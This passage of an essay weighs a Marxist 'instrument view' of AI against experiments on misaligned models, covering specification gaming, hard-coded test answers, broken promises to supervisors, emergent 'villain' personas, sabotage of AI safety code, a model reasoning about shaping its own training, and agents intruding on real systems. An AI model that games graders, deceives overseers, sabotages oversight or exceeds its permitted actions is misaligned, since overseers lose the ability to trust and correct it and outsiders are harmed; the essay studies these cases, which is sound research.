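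None of this shows that any existing model has a goal that nobody intended. That question has to be tested by experiment, and Blix and Glimmer's point about text without an author is a useful warning against relying on what a model writes about itself. A chatbot's statement that it longs to be free is as poor a guide to its goals as the Replit agent's message about panic. We infer the Go program's goal from its play, though it produces no text about wanting to win.

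### If the power really belongs to capital

AI would be no safer even if the critics were right that people are really afraid of capital. Marx thought that the powers people attribute to commodities really do rule their lives, and that they continue to do so even when people understand this. Levant agrees that the domination is real, since he says that what people dread is already here.

A safety researcher could accept almost everything that Blix and Glimmer write about executives and become more worried. According to them, no executive is "properly free to will otherwise", and executives answer every moral objection by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. On this theory, a company that discovers its best-selling model is pursuing the wrong goal will be under heavy pressure to keep selling it.

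Villarreal is more hopeful about owners because he thinks Marxists exaggerate how much capital constrains what owners can do. He cites the long decline of investment in industry as evidence that capitalists can resist the pressure to invest and expand if they do not face too much competition from one another. If he is right, the four companies in Foster's figures might agree to slow down AI development, but if Blix and Glimmer are right, only an outside force such as a government or a strong labor movement could make them.

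Public ownership, which Levant favors, would help with part of the problem. A public laboratory would have no shareholders pressing it to release a model before testing was complete, though ministers who wanted to beat a rival country might do the same. But its engineers would still need a way to train a model that reliably does what the public wants.

### The claim that AI is inevitable

The charge of fetishism succeeds against people who talk about the course of AI as though no one were choosing it. Foster quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar computer work within 12 to 18 months. Even if a model becomes able to do an accountant's work, she will lose her job to it only if her employer decides to replace her, and he has that power because he owns the firm. Saying that AI itself will take her job is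 therefore fetishism in Marx's sense.

Hollywood writers showed in 2023 that such outcomes can be negotiated. Blix and Glimmer describe how the Writers Guild of America went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from replacing writers with AI. The contract did not change what the models could do, but it took away some of the studios' power to use them against writers. Crawford likewise points to cities that banned facial recognition, and she calls for a politics of refusal in which people ask why they should use AI at all.

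People can warn about rogue AI without thinking it inevitable. Some do talk as if superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone decides, and Crawford's criticism fits them. But Christiano asked developers to stop improving their training algorithms, which would make no sense if he thought they could not. He and Crawford both want people to refuse some uses of AI or some ways of building it. They differ over what happens after people have agreed to build and run a system. The writers' contract can keep a studio from replacing writers with a model, but it does not affect how the model carries out the tasks the studio may still give it.

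## Can a product of social labor have goals of its own?

Some Marxists reject the idea of an AI with its own goals. They argue that people made everything in the system, so any purpose in it must be human. Germogen Pospelov relied on the same reasoning in his remark about chess tournaments between programmers.

### The argument from origin

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system consists entirely of human labor and knowledge.
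2. A product has no purposes except those that people put into it.
3. Therefore, any purpose in an AI system is a human purpose.

The first premise is close to the truth. In her Spectre essay on AI realism, Holly Lewis counts miners, ocean cable technicians, teachers and landfill workers among the people whose labor produced AI, along with everyone who cared for them. A data center also contains silicon and uses river water, but nobody thinks these give it purposes.

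The conclusion is ambiguous, because "a human purpose" can mean a purpose that came from people or a purpose that some person has. Suppose a model learns from thousands of revenge stories to take revenge on users who insult it. That purpose came from the people who wrote the stories, but neither they nor the company wanted the model to have it. In the first sense, the conclusion is compatible with everything Christiano fears. In the second, it would rule out his fear, but only if a product cannot have a purpose that nobody wanted it to have, which is the point in dispute.

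The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a series for the Canadian Socialist Project, describes AI agents as complex software that carries out a directive by breaking it into smaller tasks and making the necessary decisions without further human prompts or oversight. A person supplies the directive, but on this description no person chooses the smaller tasks, so an unwanted purpose could enter when the agent chooses them.

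Lewis denies that machines are ethical agents and holds people responsible for AI, but she does not conclude that AI will do what people want. She says she will never imply that neural networks think, and she insists that "we are the ethical agents, not the machines". But she also says that engineers can build large networks without understanding them, and that error-prone models designed to act as agents could cause disasters.

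### A child, a guard dog, a company and capital

Suppose two bakers raise their daughter to take over the bakery. Everything she knows about work, money and fairness comes from them, her teachers and the books they gave her. She grows up to organize a strike at the bakery. Her aim came from other people, but it is still hers, and her parents never wanted it. A defender of the argument can reply that her parents' labor did not make her brain or her hunger, so she is not a product in the relevant sense.

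A guard dog is closer to being a product, and Marx counted domesticated animals as products of labor. For generations, breeders kept the dogs that barked at strangers, without knowing what in their brains made them bark. Such a dog may also guard the sofa against its owner. Training an AI by reward may likewise strengthen a broader tendency than anyone wanted. But breeders started with an animal that already had drives, so the same reply applies.

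That reply does not work for a company, which consists of people, property and contracts. The editors of a newspaper may all despise gossip and still fill the paper with it, because the owner judges each of them by the number of readers. People carry out every step at the newspaper and any of them could refuse, but when an AI agent works overnight, nobody is there to refuse a step.

Capital is the hardest case for a Marxist who denies that a product of labor can have goals of its own. Marx held that labor makes capital, that capital then rules labor, and that it pursues its own increase although nobody gave it that goal. Capital could not have this goal if products could have only the purposes people put into them. A Marxist could say that capital's aim is just a figure of speech for what owners do under competition. This is reasonable, but it makes the instrument view harder to defend, because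 any purpose in an AI system must then belong to some person. Someone who thinks capital really has an aim has already accepted that a human product can acquire a purpose nobody wanted.

### Taking part in social life

If culture forms the whole human mind, as Ilyenkov believed, a Marxist cannot deny goals to AI merely because of its social origin. Writers in this tradition have suggested further requirements for having goals, such as taking part in social life, having a living body with needs, and being able to handle contradiction.

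Villarreal argued in 2023 that language models already meet a version of the social condition. He drew on the French Marxist Louis Althusser (1918–90), who held that institutions turn individuals into subjects by addressing them, which he called interpellation. When a policeman shouts "hey, you" in the street, the person who turns around comes to see herself as a suspect. Villarreal pointed out that a model told it is a reporter or a scientist will write like one. In early 2023, when a journalist explained the idea of a "shadow self" to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, it wrote that it loved him and wanted to escape its engineers' control. Villarreal thought the conversation had led Sydney to reproduce a pattern from human writing.

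Villarreal concluded that a language model can be "a non-conscious subject". Someone who hears a preacher has private thoughts about what the preacher wants, and these limit how much the sermon changes her. The models of 2023 mostly lacked such thoughts, so he compared the user to a voice inside the model's head. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which partly makes up for this lack.

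Villarreal uses "experience" loosely, since by his standard any program that takes in text has experiences. But his essay shows that a Marxist can start from a machine's social origin and conclude that the machine is a subject, contrary to the argument from origin.

AI agents now interact with people and each other beyond single conversations. *Agents of Chaos* reports a study in which twenty people interacted for two weeks with agents that had lasting memory, email and chat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents rather than people drive the conversation. Some of the largest posts on Moltbook speculated that agents should treat the model Claude as a god. If social life consists of exchanging messages and remembering what others have said, these agents take part in it. But they do not take part as Meshcheryakov's pupils did at Zagorsk, where a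 child learned to use a spoon because she was hungry.

Villarreal also used interpellation to argue against an AI catastrophe. Developers can give a model its values in ordinary language, he reasoned, so no one would have reason to build a machine with a fixed goal that conversation couldn't change. He expected some people to give AI systems antisocial roles. But his argument assumes that what a developer tells a model will determine what it does, and a tendency strengthened by training might persist whatever role the model is given. By October 2026 he was less reassuring. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) says current methods are on track for artificial general intelligence "with all the associated risks", and he stands by his earlier guess that it could arrive by 2040.

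### Needs and contradictions

The most careful case that agency requires something like a living body comes from outside Marxism. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) sets three conditions for an agent and illustrates them with a bacterium swimming toward sugar. The bacterium produces and maintains itself, including the membrane that separates it from the water (individuality). Because it must keep doing so or die, sugar is good for it and poison is bad (normativity). It is also the source of its own movement toward the sugar (interactional asymmetry). The third condition is needed because a hospital patient whom a nurse is washing meets the first two but is not acting.

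According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People keep it running, and nothing it writes helps to maintain it. Its developers choose the error that training reduces, and the model loses nothing if it does badly. It also runs only when prompted, although they grant that it becomes more of a source of its own behavior when software feeds its output back to it. They still call its output "purpose-structured", because a model trained on people's plans can produce plans, and say its text gets its meaning from the writing it was trained on. Ivashchuk similarly claims that a neural network has no life at stake, but Barandiaran and Almendros explain what having a life at stake contributes.

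Barandiaran and Almendros's theory may be right about life and autonomy and still be of little use for judging danger. Some torpedoes of the Second World War steered toward the sound of a ship's engines. Such a torpedo had no needs, and it fails the theory's first two conditions as badly as a language model does. Its makers wanted it to sink enemy ships, but it followed noise and could turn back toward the submarine that had fired it, so German crews had orders to dive and keep silent after firing one. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that people who dismiss language models as stupid machines overlook what the models can do.

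They compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos to know what he is doing. The comparison can also support the view that a model can have goals. The hero uses his notes to pursue his wife's killer for months, and he writes himself a false clue that sends him after a different man. An agent that keeps notes could likewise pursue an aim over many sessions, and change it, while its weights stay fixed.

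Ilyenkov's remaining condition is working through a contradiction instead of just removing it. Agents meet practical contradictions every day. Suppose a manager tells an agent to finish a repair by morning and to change nothing without her permission, then goes to bed. The agent might wait, find a repair it can test on a copy, or quietly ignore the second instruction. Testing on a copy is the most intelligent response, but an agent that ignores the instruction may be pursuing a result just as steadily. The condition may therefore help us judge whether a machine thinks, but not whether it has a goal.

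### Predicting a machine by its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought that whether something has goals depends on how best to predict its behavior. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but an opponent assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expects it to take her undefended queen. Dennett called this the intentional stance. If we can reliably predict what a system will do in this way, then in his view it has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters.

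Dennett also had a reply to the argument from origin. In 1987 he imagined someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen inside a robot that must protect him until then. He cannot foresee every danger, so he has to build the robot to make its own plans. Some of these might be foolish, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. Dennett argued that the robot's origin is no reason to say its purposes are really the builder's. Natural selection shaped people for reproduction in much the same way, yet many people choose to have no children, and we still regard our purposes as our own.

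Barandiaran and Almendros worry that the intentional stance leads people to credit chatbots with commitment, trust and empathy. That is a real risk, but the stance does not require people to credit them with these qualities. A bank can use a burglar's goals to predict what he will do without trusting him. The two accounts disagree more about what a goal is than about what an agent will do next, and the safety researchers' argument depends only on goals in Dennett's weaker sense.

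The intentional stance is hard to apply in practice because several goals may predict the same behavior. A coding agent that passes all its tests might be trying to write working software or just to pass the tests. To tell which, someone has to create a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, such as a test that contains a mistake.

### When a goal is the system's own

We can say that an AI system has a goal of its own if the goal meets three conditions.

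- **It guides behavior.** The system chooses actions that bring the result closer, and if someone blocks one route, it looks for another.
- **It holds across situations.** The system pursues the same result in different tasks, under different wording and when playing different roles.
- **Neither the maker, the owner nor any user wanted it.** For this purpose, a thief who hides an instruction in an email that the agent reads counts as a user.

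This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "one's own goal", since a daughter who wants to run the family bakery has a goal of her own even if her parents share it. The third condition is there because, on the instrument view, no such goal can exist. None of the conditions requires consciousness, needs, or the power to create value.

A Go program meets the first condition but fails the third because its makers wanted it to win. An agent that looks for a password to finish a repair probably fails the second, since it will not need the password for its next task.

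The third condition can be hard to judge because a company may reward something it would never admit to wanting. If a chatbot flatters people and they keep paying for it, a Marxist will suspect that the owner wanted the flattery. One way to check is to see what the company does once it knows about the flattery. If it leaves a profitable fault alone, the goal has become the company's as well, wherever it came from.

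Marxists who expect machine workers disagree about whether owners would allow them goals of their own. In *Free Robot Labour!*, Hughes (2026) introduces a book by the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly, who argues that AI agents could become laborers that produce surplus value. Capitalists would then have reason to let them sell their own labor, as people do, and the machines would become comrades in the struggle against capitalism. Villarreal (2023) instead expected owners to keep productive machines from becoming self-aware, so that they could never take part in class struggle. Both predictions assume that owners will know what their machines want. Kelly's also assumes that the machines will want what human workers want, but an agent with a goal of its own might not care about either side.

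### Agents that wrote like Marxists

In February 2026, Hall, Imas and Nguyen published *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an experiment that seemed to show AI agents acquiring political aims at work. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A manager accepted the work quickly in half of the sessions and, in the other half, rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". The experimenters also varied the pay, which was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip or skewed toward a human-operated system. Some managers were polite and others curt, and some agents learned that poor workers might be "shut down and replaced". Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7 and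 wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system. They agreed more that "society needs radical restructuring", and the words that most distinguished their writing were "unionize" and "hierarchy". The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale. For Sonnet, the standardized effect (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) was −0.6, which researchers usually call medium to large. A small shift can produce an effect of that size when a model's answers vary little. If Sonnet's shift was at the top of the range, about 0.3 points, its answers typically varied by only about half a point.

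Pay, manners and threats made little difference. The result for pay is hard to explain if the agents had discovered their interests as workers, since a pay cut decided by a coin flip is an obvious grievance. It is also hard to explain if they were repeating what people write about exploitation, because people write a great deal about unfair pay. Pay may have had little effect because the agents read about it in a single message, whereas the rejections filled most of the conversation.

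In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. New agents that read notes from the repetitive job expressed less faith in the system, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about rules that managers enforce arbitrarily, but advised it to "simply execute the task as given".

The experiment does not test the first condition for a goal, because the agents had nothing to do except write. Gemini's note even recommends obedience. The follow-up partly supports the second condition, since the attitude carried over to an easier job, but the new agents had just read a complaint and may only have continued in the same voice. The third condition is the easiest to meet, since nobody had asked for radical views. Hall, Imas and Nguyen themselves caution that the agents were in a sense "roleplaying"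 people who do such work, and that some of the writing showed awareness of a test.

In The Wire, the computer scientist Subhamoy Maitra dismissed the excitement, writing that a language model that criticizes exploitation no more believes in Marxism than a calculator believes in arithmetic. He added that a model trained on management literature might praise productivity instead. He is probably right about these agents, but an agent might refuse or sabotage work without believing in Marxism, just as a calculator adds correctly without believing in arithmetic.

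*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such stated beliefs at least fit together. A small language model played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey, while a second copy tried to make their beliefs more extreme. Strengthening a belief that a character cared about, such as that retirement improves life, also strengthened related beliefs. It had much less effect on a belief the character thought unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The answers therefore have some structure, but so do the beliefs of a novelist's characters, and the model faced no consequences for saying that it was more willing to go to war.

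To find out whether overwork gives an agent a goal, researchers would have to watch what it does when nobody asks about politics. They could have overworked agents divide a bonus between workers and managers, and let them send messages to other agents. They could also tell some agents to play the manager who had rejected the work. If the agents divide the money as instructed, their Marxism was limited to what they wrote. If they favor the workers until someone assigns them the manager's role, they are following a role. The case for a goal would be much stronger if they favored the workers in both roles and found another way to do so after researchers blocked the first.

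## What experiments on misaligned models show about the instrument view, 2016–2026

The overworked agents could only write about their jobs. In other experiments, models have cheated on tests, broken promises and sabotaged code. This misconduct can count for or against the instrument view only if we know in advance what kinds of failure are compatible with the view.

### What each view predicts

If the instrument view is right, a model's failures should either be malfunctions, as when a taxi's steering pulls to the left, or serve someone's interest, as when a taxi driver takes detours because his firm charges by the mile. If a model can have goals of its own, some of its failures should be carried out competently, recur in different situations and serve nobody's interest.

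A taxi may keep going the wrong way because its steering is faulty or because its driver earns more by taking detours. Switching to a flat fare would help us tell which, since the driver would stop taking detours but faulty steering would still pull the car left. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing what it stands to gain.

Language models can write in the voice of any character in their training text. A model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous robots may continue such a story when its situation resembles one. A failure may therefore come from a defective tool, a character learned from human text, or a goal of the system's own. These explanations can overlap, since characters have goals too. If a model played the same character in every task and nobody wanted it to, that character's goal would pass the test for a goal of the system's own.

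Some misconduct fits the instrument view well. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, describes tests in which GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. The goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced how much it deceived. A person supplied the goal that the lie served, and a real company would benefit from such a lie.

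### The boat race and its successors

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

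This is the standard example of specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score while defeating the score's purpose. The agent had not learned from human text, so it was not playing a character. It also drove too skillfully to call its behavior a malfunction, although a defender of the instrument view can say that the defect was in the score, which people chose. One game could not show whether the agent was pursuing points or had only learned a high-scoring series of turns.

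A correct score does not always prevent the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a later agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. The score was exactly what the designers intended, so this time the fault was in the examples, as it was for the perceptron that never saw two bright pixels. Unlike the perceptron, this agent acted on what it had learned, and it still got past obstacles competently as it ran towards the end of the level, where the coin no longer was.

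Coding models now game their scores in more varied ways. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected test answers into their programs, train other models on data meant for testing them, and play down problems in their work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A summary of that exercise, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

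Most of the successes were therefore honest, but a customer who sees only that the tests passed cannot tell which ones. The cheating may also benefit a company, which can advertise a high score until its customers notice that the software does not work. Redwood Research calls the misconduct "still somewhat incoherent", which we would expect of a defective tool, but adds that it increasingly centers on doing well in training and evaluations.

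### Management by numbers

Marxists have a good explanation of why models are trained to meet a score instead of the purpose behind it, because factories have managed workers this way for two centuries. A manager who cannot watch everyone pays for something measurable. Marx observed in *Capital* that piece wages reduce the need for supervision, since the form of the wage itself controls the work. Similarly, a company that trains a model on millions of tasks cannot pay a careful person to judge every answer, so it and its rivals use cheap automatic graders.

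The problem can also arise without private ownership. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted their output in tons. A Marxist can answer that the Soviet Union kept the capitalist habit of ruling people by numbers. If so, a public AI laboratory could keep that habit too.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

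The comparison with factory work also complicates the instrument view. Unlike looms, weavers can cheat on a piece rate. People cheat on a measure because they want something other than what the manager wants, so a model that cheats as a weaver does is less like a tool than the Marxist account requires. A defender can reply that cheating requires no purpose, because training strengthens any behavior that happens to score well. To settle this, researchers must find out whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes about the score.

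### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran that test in July 2026. To tell whether models try to please their users or their grader, the researchers gave them false beliefs that made those goals conflict.

They wrote fictional news articles, textbooks and academic papers and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the language Python), while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

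grader gap = *P*(comprehension | grader likes comprehensions) − *P*(comprehension | grader likes loops).

The reversal controls for the possibility that the documents only drew attention to list comprehensions. If they did, both copies would use more of them, and the increase would cancel out. The researchers also worried that a model might infer that users shared the grader's taste, so the documents always gave the rival party the opposite preference.

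They applied the method to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. These came from a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents instead set users against developers, or either of them against an invented European regulation.

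In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

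Each figure is based on about 300 trials, according to the technical paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It kept the promise mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to favor a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap always matched the party the model had been trained to favor. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

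A malfunction explains these results poorly, because the late checkpoint could behave either way, and which way it behaved depended on its belief about the grader. The learned-character explanation, that the model might have been playing one of the many selfish machines in human writing, fits better. But both checkpoints had learned from the same human writing, so that writing alone cannot explain why the gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Reinforcement learning must have added something, even if it only strengthened an existing character.

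A Marxist could object that the grader belongs to the company. The company can sell finished work but perhaps not honesty, so a model that breaks its promise serves what the company really wants, whatever its leaders say. This is plausible for the promises, but the checkpoints also followed the grader's preference for one style of loop, which makes nobody any money. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model returned 4, which helped neither the user nor the company.

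This is the strongest experimental evidence so far that training can produce a goal nobody wanted, but it does not show that the models had a settled goal. On the tests aimed at reward seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39–42% of transcripts. The method also cannot distinguish between a model valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and using it to protect some other aim. OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, models' reasoning about tests sometimes became so elaborate that researchers could not say whether a model believed it was in training. The two checkpoints had not yet gone through safety training, and no customer ever used them.

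### Why varied training might favor reward seeking

Some models earn high rewards by thinking about reward, while others do so without thinking about it. The post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when reinforcement learning should favor the first kind. It hypothesizes that reward seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied.

Suppose, for example, that a model at first thinks about its grader once in 10,000 attempts and uses a habit suited to the task once in 100, and that each round of training doubles the odds of whatever earned a reward. After ten rounds on one kind of task, the odds of both have doubled ten times, so the habit is still much more likely. If the ten rounds instead cover ten different kinds of task, each of which needs its own habit, the odds of each habit double only once, to about 1 in 50. Thinking about the grader helps with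 every task, so its odds double ten times, to about 1 in 10, and it becomes more likely than any of the habits.

The example assumes that thinking about the grader carries over from one task to another but habits do not. Real habits carry over to some extent, which would weaken the effect. In *Physics of RL*, thinking about reward could start out much rarer and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

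A Marxist can explain why the training is varied, since a company that wants to sell one model for many jobs has to train it on many kinds of work. Commercial pressure would then produce a tendency that the company does not want. The company's purpose would explain why it chose the tasks, but we would need the mathematics to predict what the model learned from them.

### Insecure code and the villain

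In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behavior on unrelated tasks. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions that didn't involve code.

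The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The original model gave none on the eight. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for use in teaching a computer security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared.

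If insecure code had simply damaged the model, it should have done so even when the code was for a course. The course control is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the model is just a broken tool, at least for GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a much smaller model and did not get the same result. Misaligned answers appeared in 1.8–5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code for a course. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was slight.

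The control fits the idea of a learned character well, because supplying dangerous code for a class is what a teacher would do, whereas supplying it secretly suggests a malicious character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside the model. They used a program that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, and compared the features before and after the bad training. They called one of the features that became more active a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

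Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning only scored the model's own answers, so the model had no malicious text to copy. They concluded that training had probably drawn on something already present in the model. References to taking on a "bad boy" persona appeared in some models' written reasoning. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

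Nadaf tested whether the misaligned character existed in the model before the training that brought it out. He had an ordinary model read identical answers, with the speaker described first as reckless and then as cautious, and measured the difference in the model's internal activity. When he blocked this pattern throughout that training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to a model that hadn't been trained this way, they rose as high as 45.4%. But blocking the pattern also kept the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on, so the pattern may do more than represent a character.

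The villain's origin matters to Marxists because they can describe it as the past work of novelists and screenwriters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents for text that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did.

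Human writing thus supplied the villains' dialogue, but further training on it was not enough to make a model act like a villain. The form of the training also mattered, and possibly the other model's phrasing. Someone who knew only whose labor went into GPT-4o could not have predicted that training it on insecure code would make it act this way, or that presenting the code as material for a security course would prevent this.

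*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, proposing that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart and play each one coherently. If that is right, it revives the idea that misalignment is partly a defect. But this account would still have to explain the course control, since the same code should do the same damage there.

These results don't show that the models had the villain's goals. Like the overworked agents, the models mostly answered questions, and writing in favor of enslaving people is not an attempt to enslave them. But nobody had asked for the villain, and it served neither OpenAI nor the users.

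### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study in which a model's misconduct went beyond its answers to questions. They gave the model documents that mentioned ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because cheating was possible.

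When the model learned to cheat, its results worsened on every test of misalignment, though the researchers had rewarded it only for passing the coding tests. When the researchers gave it work on code for AI safety research, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary training on human ratings made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

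As the main control, the researchers again changed what the behavior meant, by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The model practiced cheating equally in both cases, so neither that practice nor general damage from training can explain most of the spread from cheating to other misconduct. A learned character can explain it, because a model that has permission to cheat is not playing the part of a dishonest character.

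*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent test in which misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models whose instructions permitted cheating stayed close to the misalignment level of those that never cheated. The researchers also tried using documents to teach a model beforehand that cheating was compatible with good behavior. The model endorsed this belief under questioning and in debate, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment as the instructions had.

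This result complicates Villarreal's hope that developers can give a model its values in ordinary language. Words were effective when they were part of the situation in which the model cheated, but not when they were a general belief that the model could recite.

How far misalignment spreads beyond the trained behavior also varies. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. This looks more like pursuit of a score than a villainous character, which should also produce bad medical advice. The sabotage at Anthropic fits both explanations, because the code was partly meant to detect cheating. Researchers could test between them by giving a cheating model a chance to sabotage something that has no bearing on its score. A model pursuing only reward would have no reason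 to do so, so sabotage would point to a villainous character.

### A model that considers its own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned during standard tests about how its actions would affect later versions of itself. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehavior and make it more likely in future. Apollo Research had not set out to find this reasoning, which Højmark and Newman noticed while reading the test transcripts. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

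In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals it took to be its developers'. A defender of the instrument view can fairly say that it was serving its makers, but it did so as an employee might hide something from her employer for what she believes is his own good. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could let a model preserve a bad goal by behaving well while training could still change that goal.

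Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward seeking during reinforcement learning. But the model may have been reproducing what people have written about AI systems that deceive their trainers, or the passages may have had little effect on what it did. The finding is an observation without a control, so it rules out none of these three explanations. One could train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs about whether their actions would shape future models, as in the July study, and see whether they then acted differently.

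### Agents that reached real computers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from that year in which Claude models did real damage during tests by breaking into other organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. These cases support the view of the models as misinformed tools, because the same actions would have been harmless if the instructions had been true. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

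The testers in the British evaluation from which Christiano took his example had deliberately turned on internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain what happened. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

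In that evaluation, the testers supplied the goal and the model chose means that nobody had approved. The incident is therefore not good evidence that the model had a goal of its own. But it counts against the view that AI is a tool that does nothing beyond what its user wants, since the model was competent, understood its task and harmed people who had nothing to do with it.

### METR's judgment of the risk

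Anthropic assessed the danger from its own models in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

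In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

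METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new experiments on the models. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR's judgment is still worth more than the company's, because METR does not sell the models and had seen examples that Anthropic kept from the public. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

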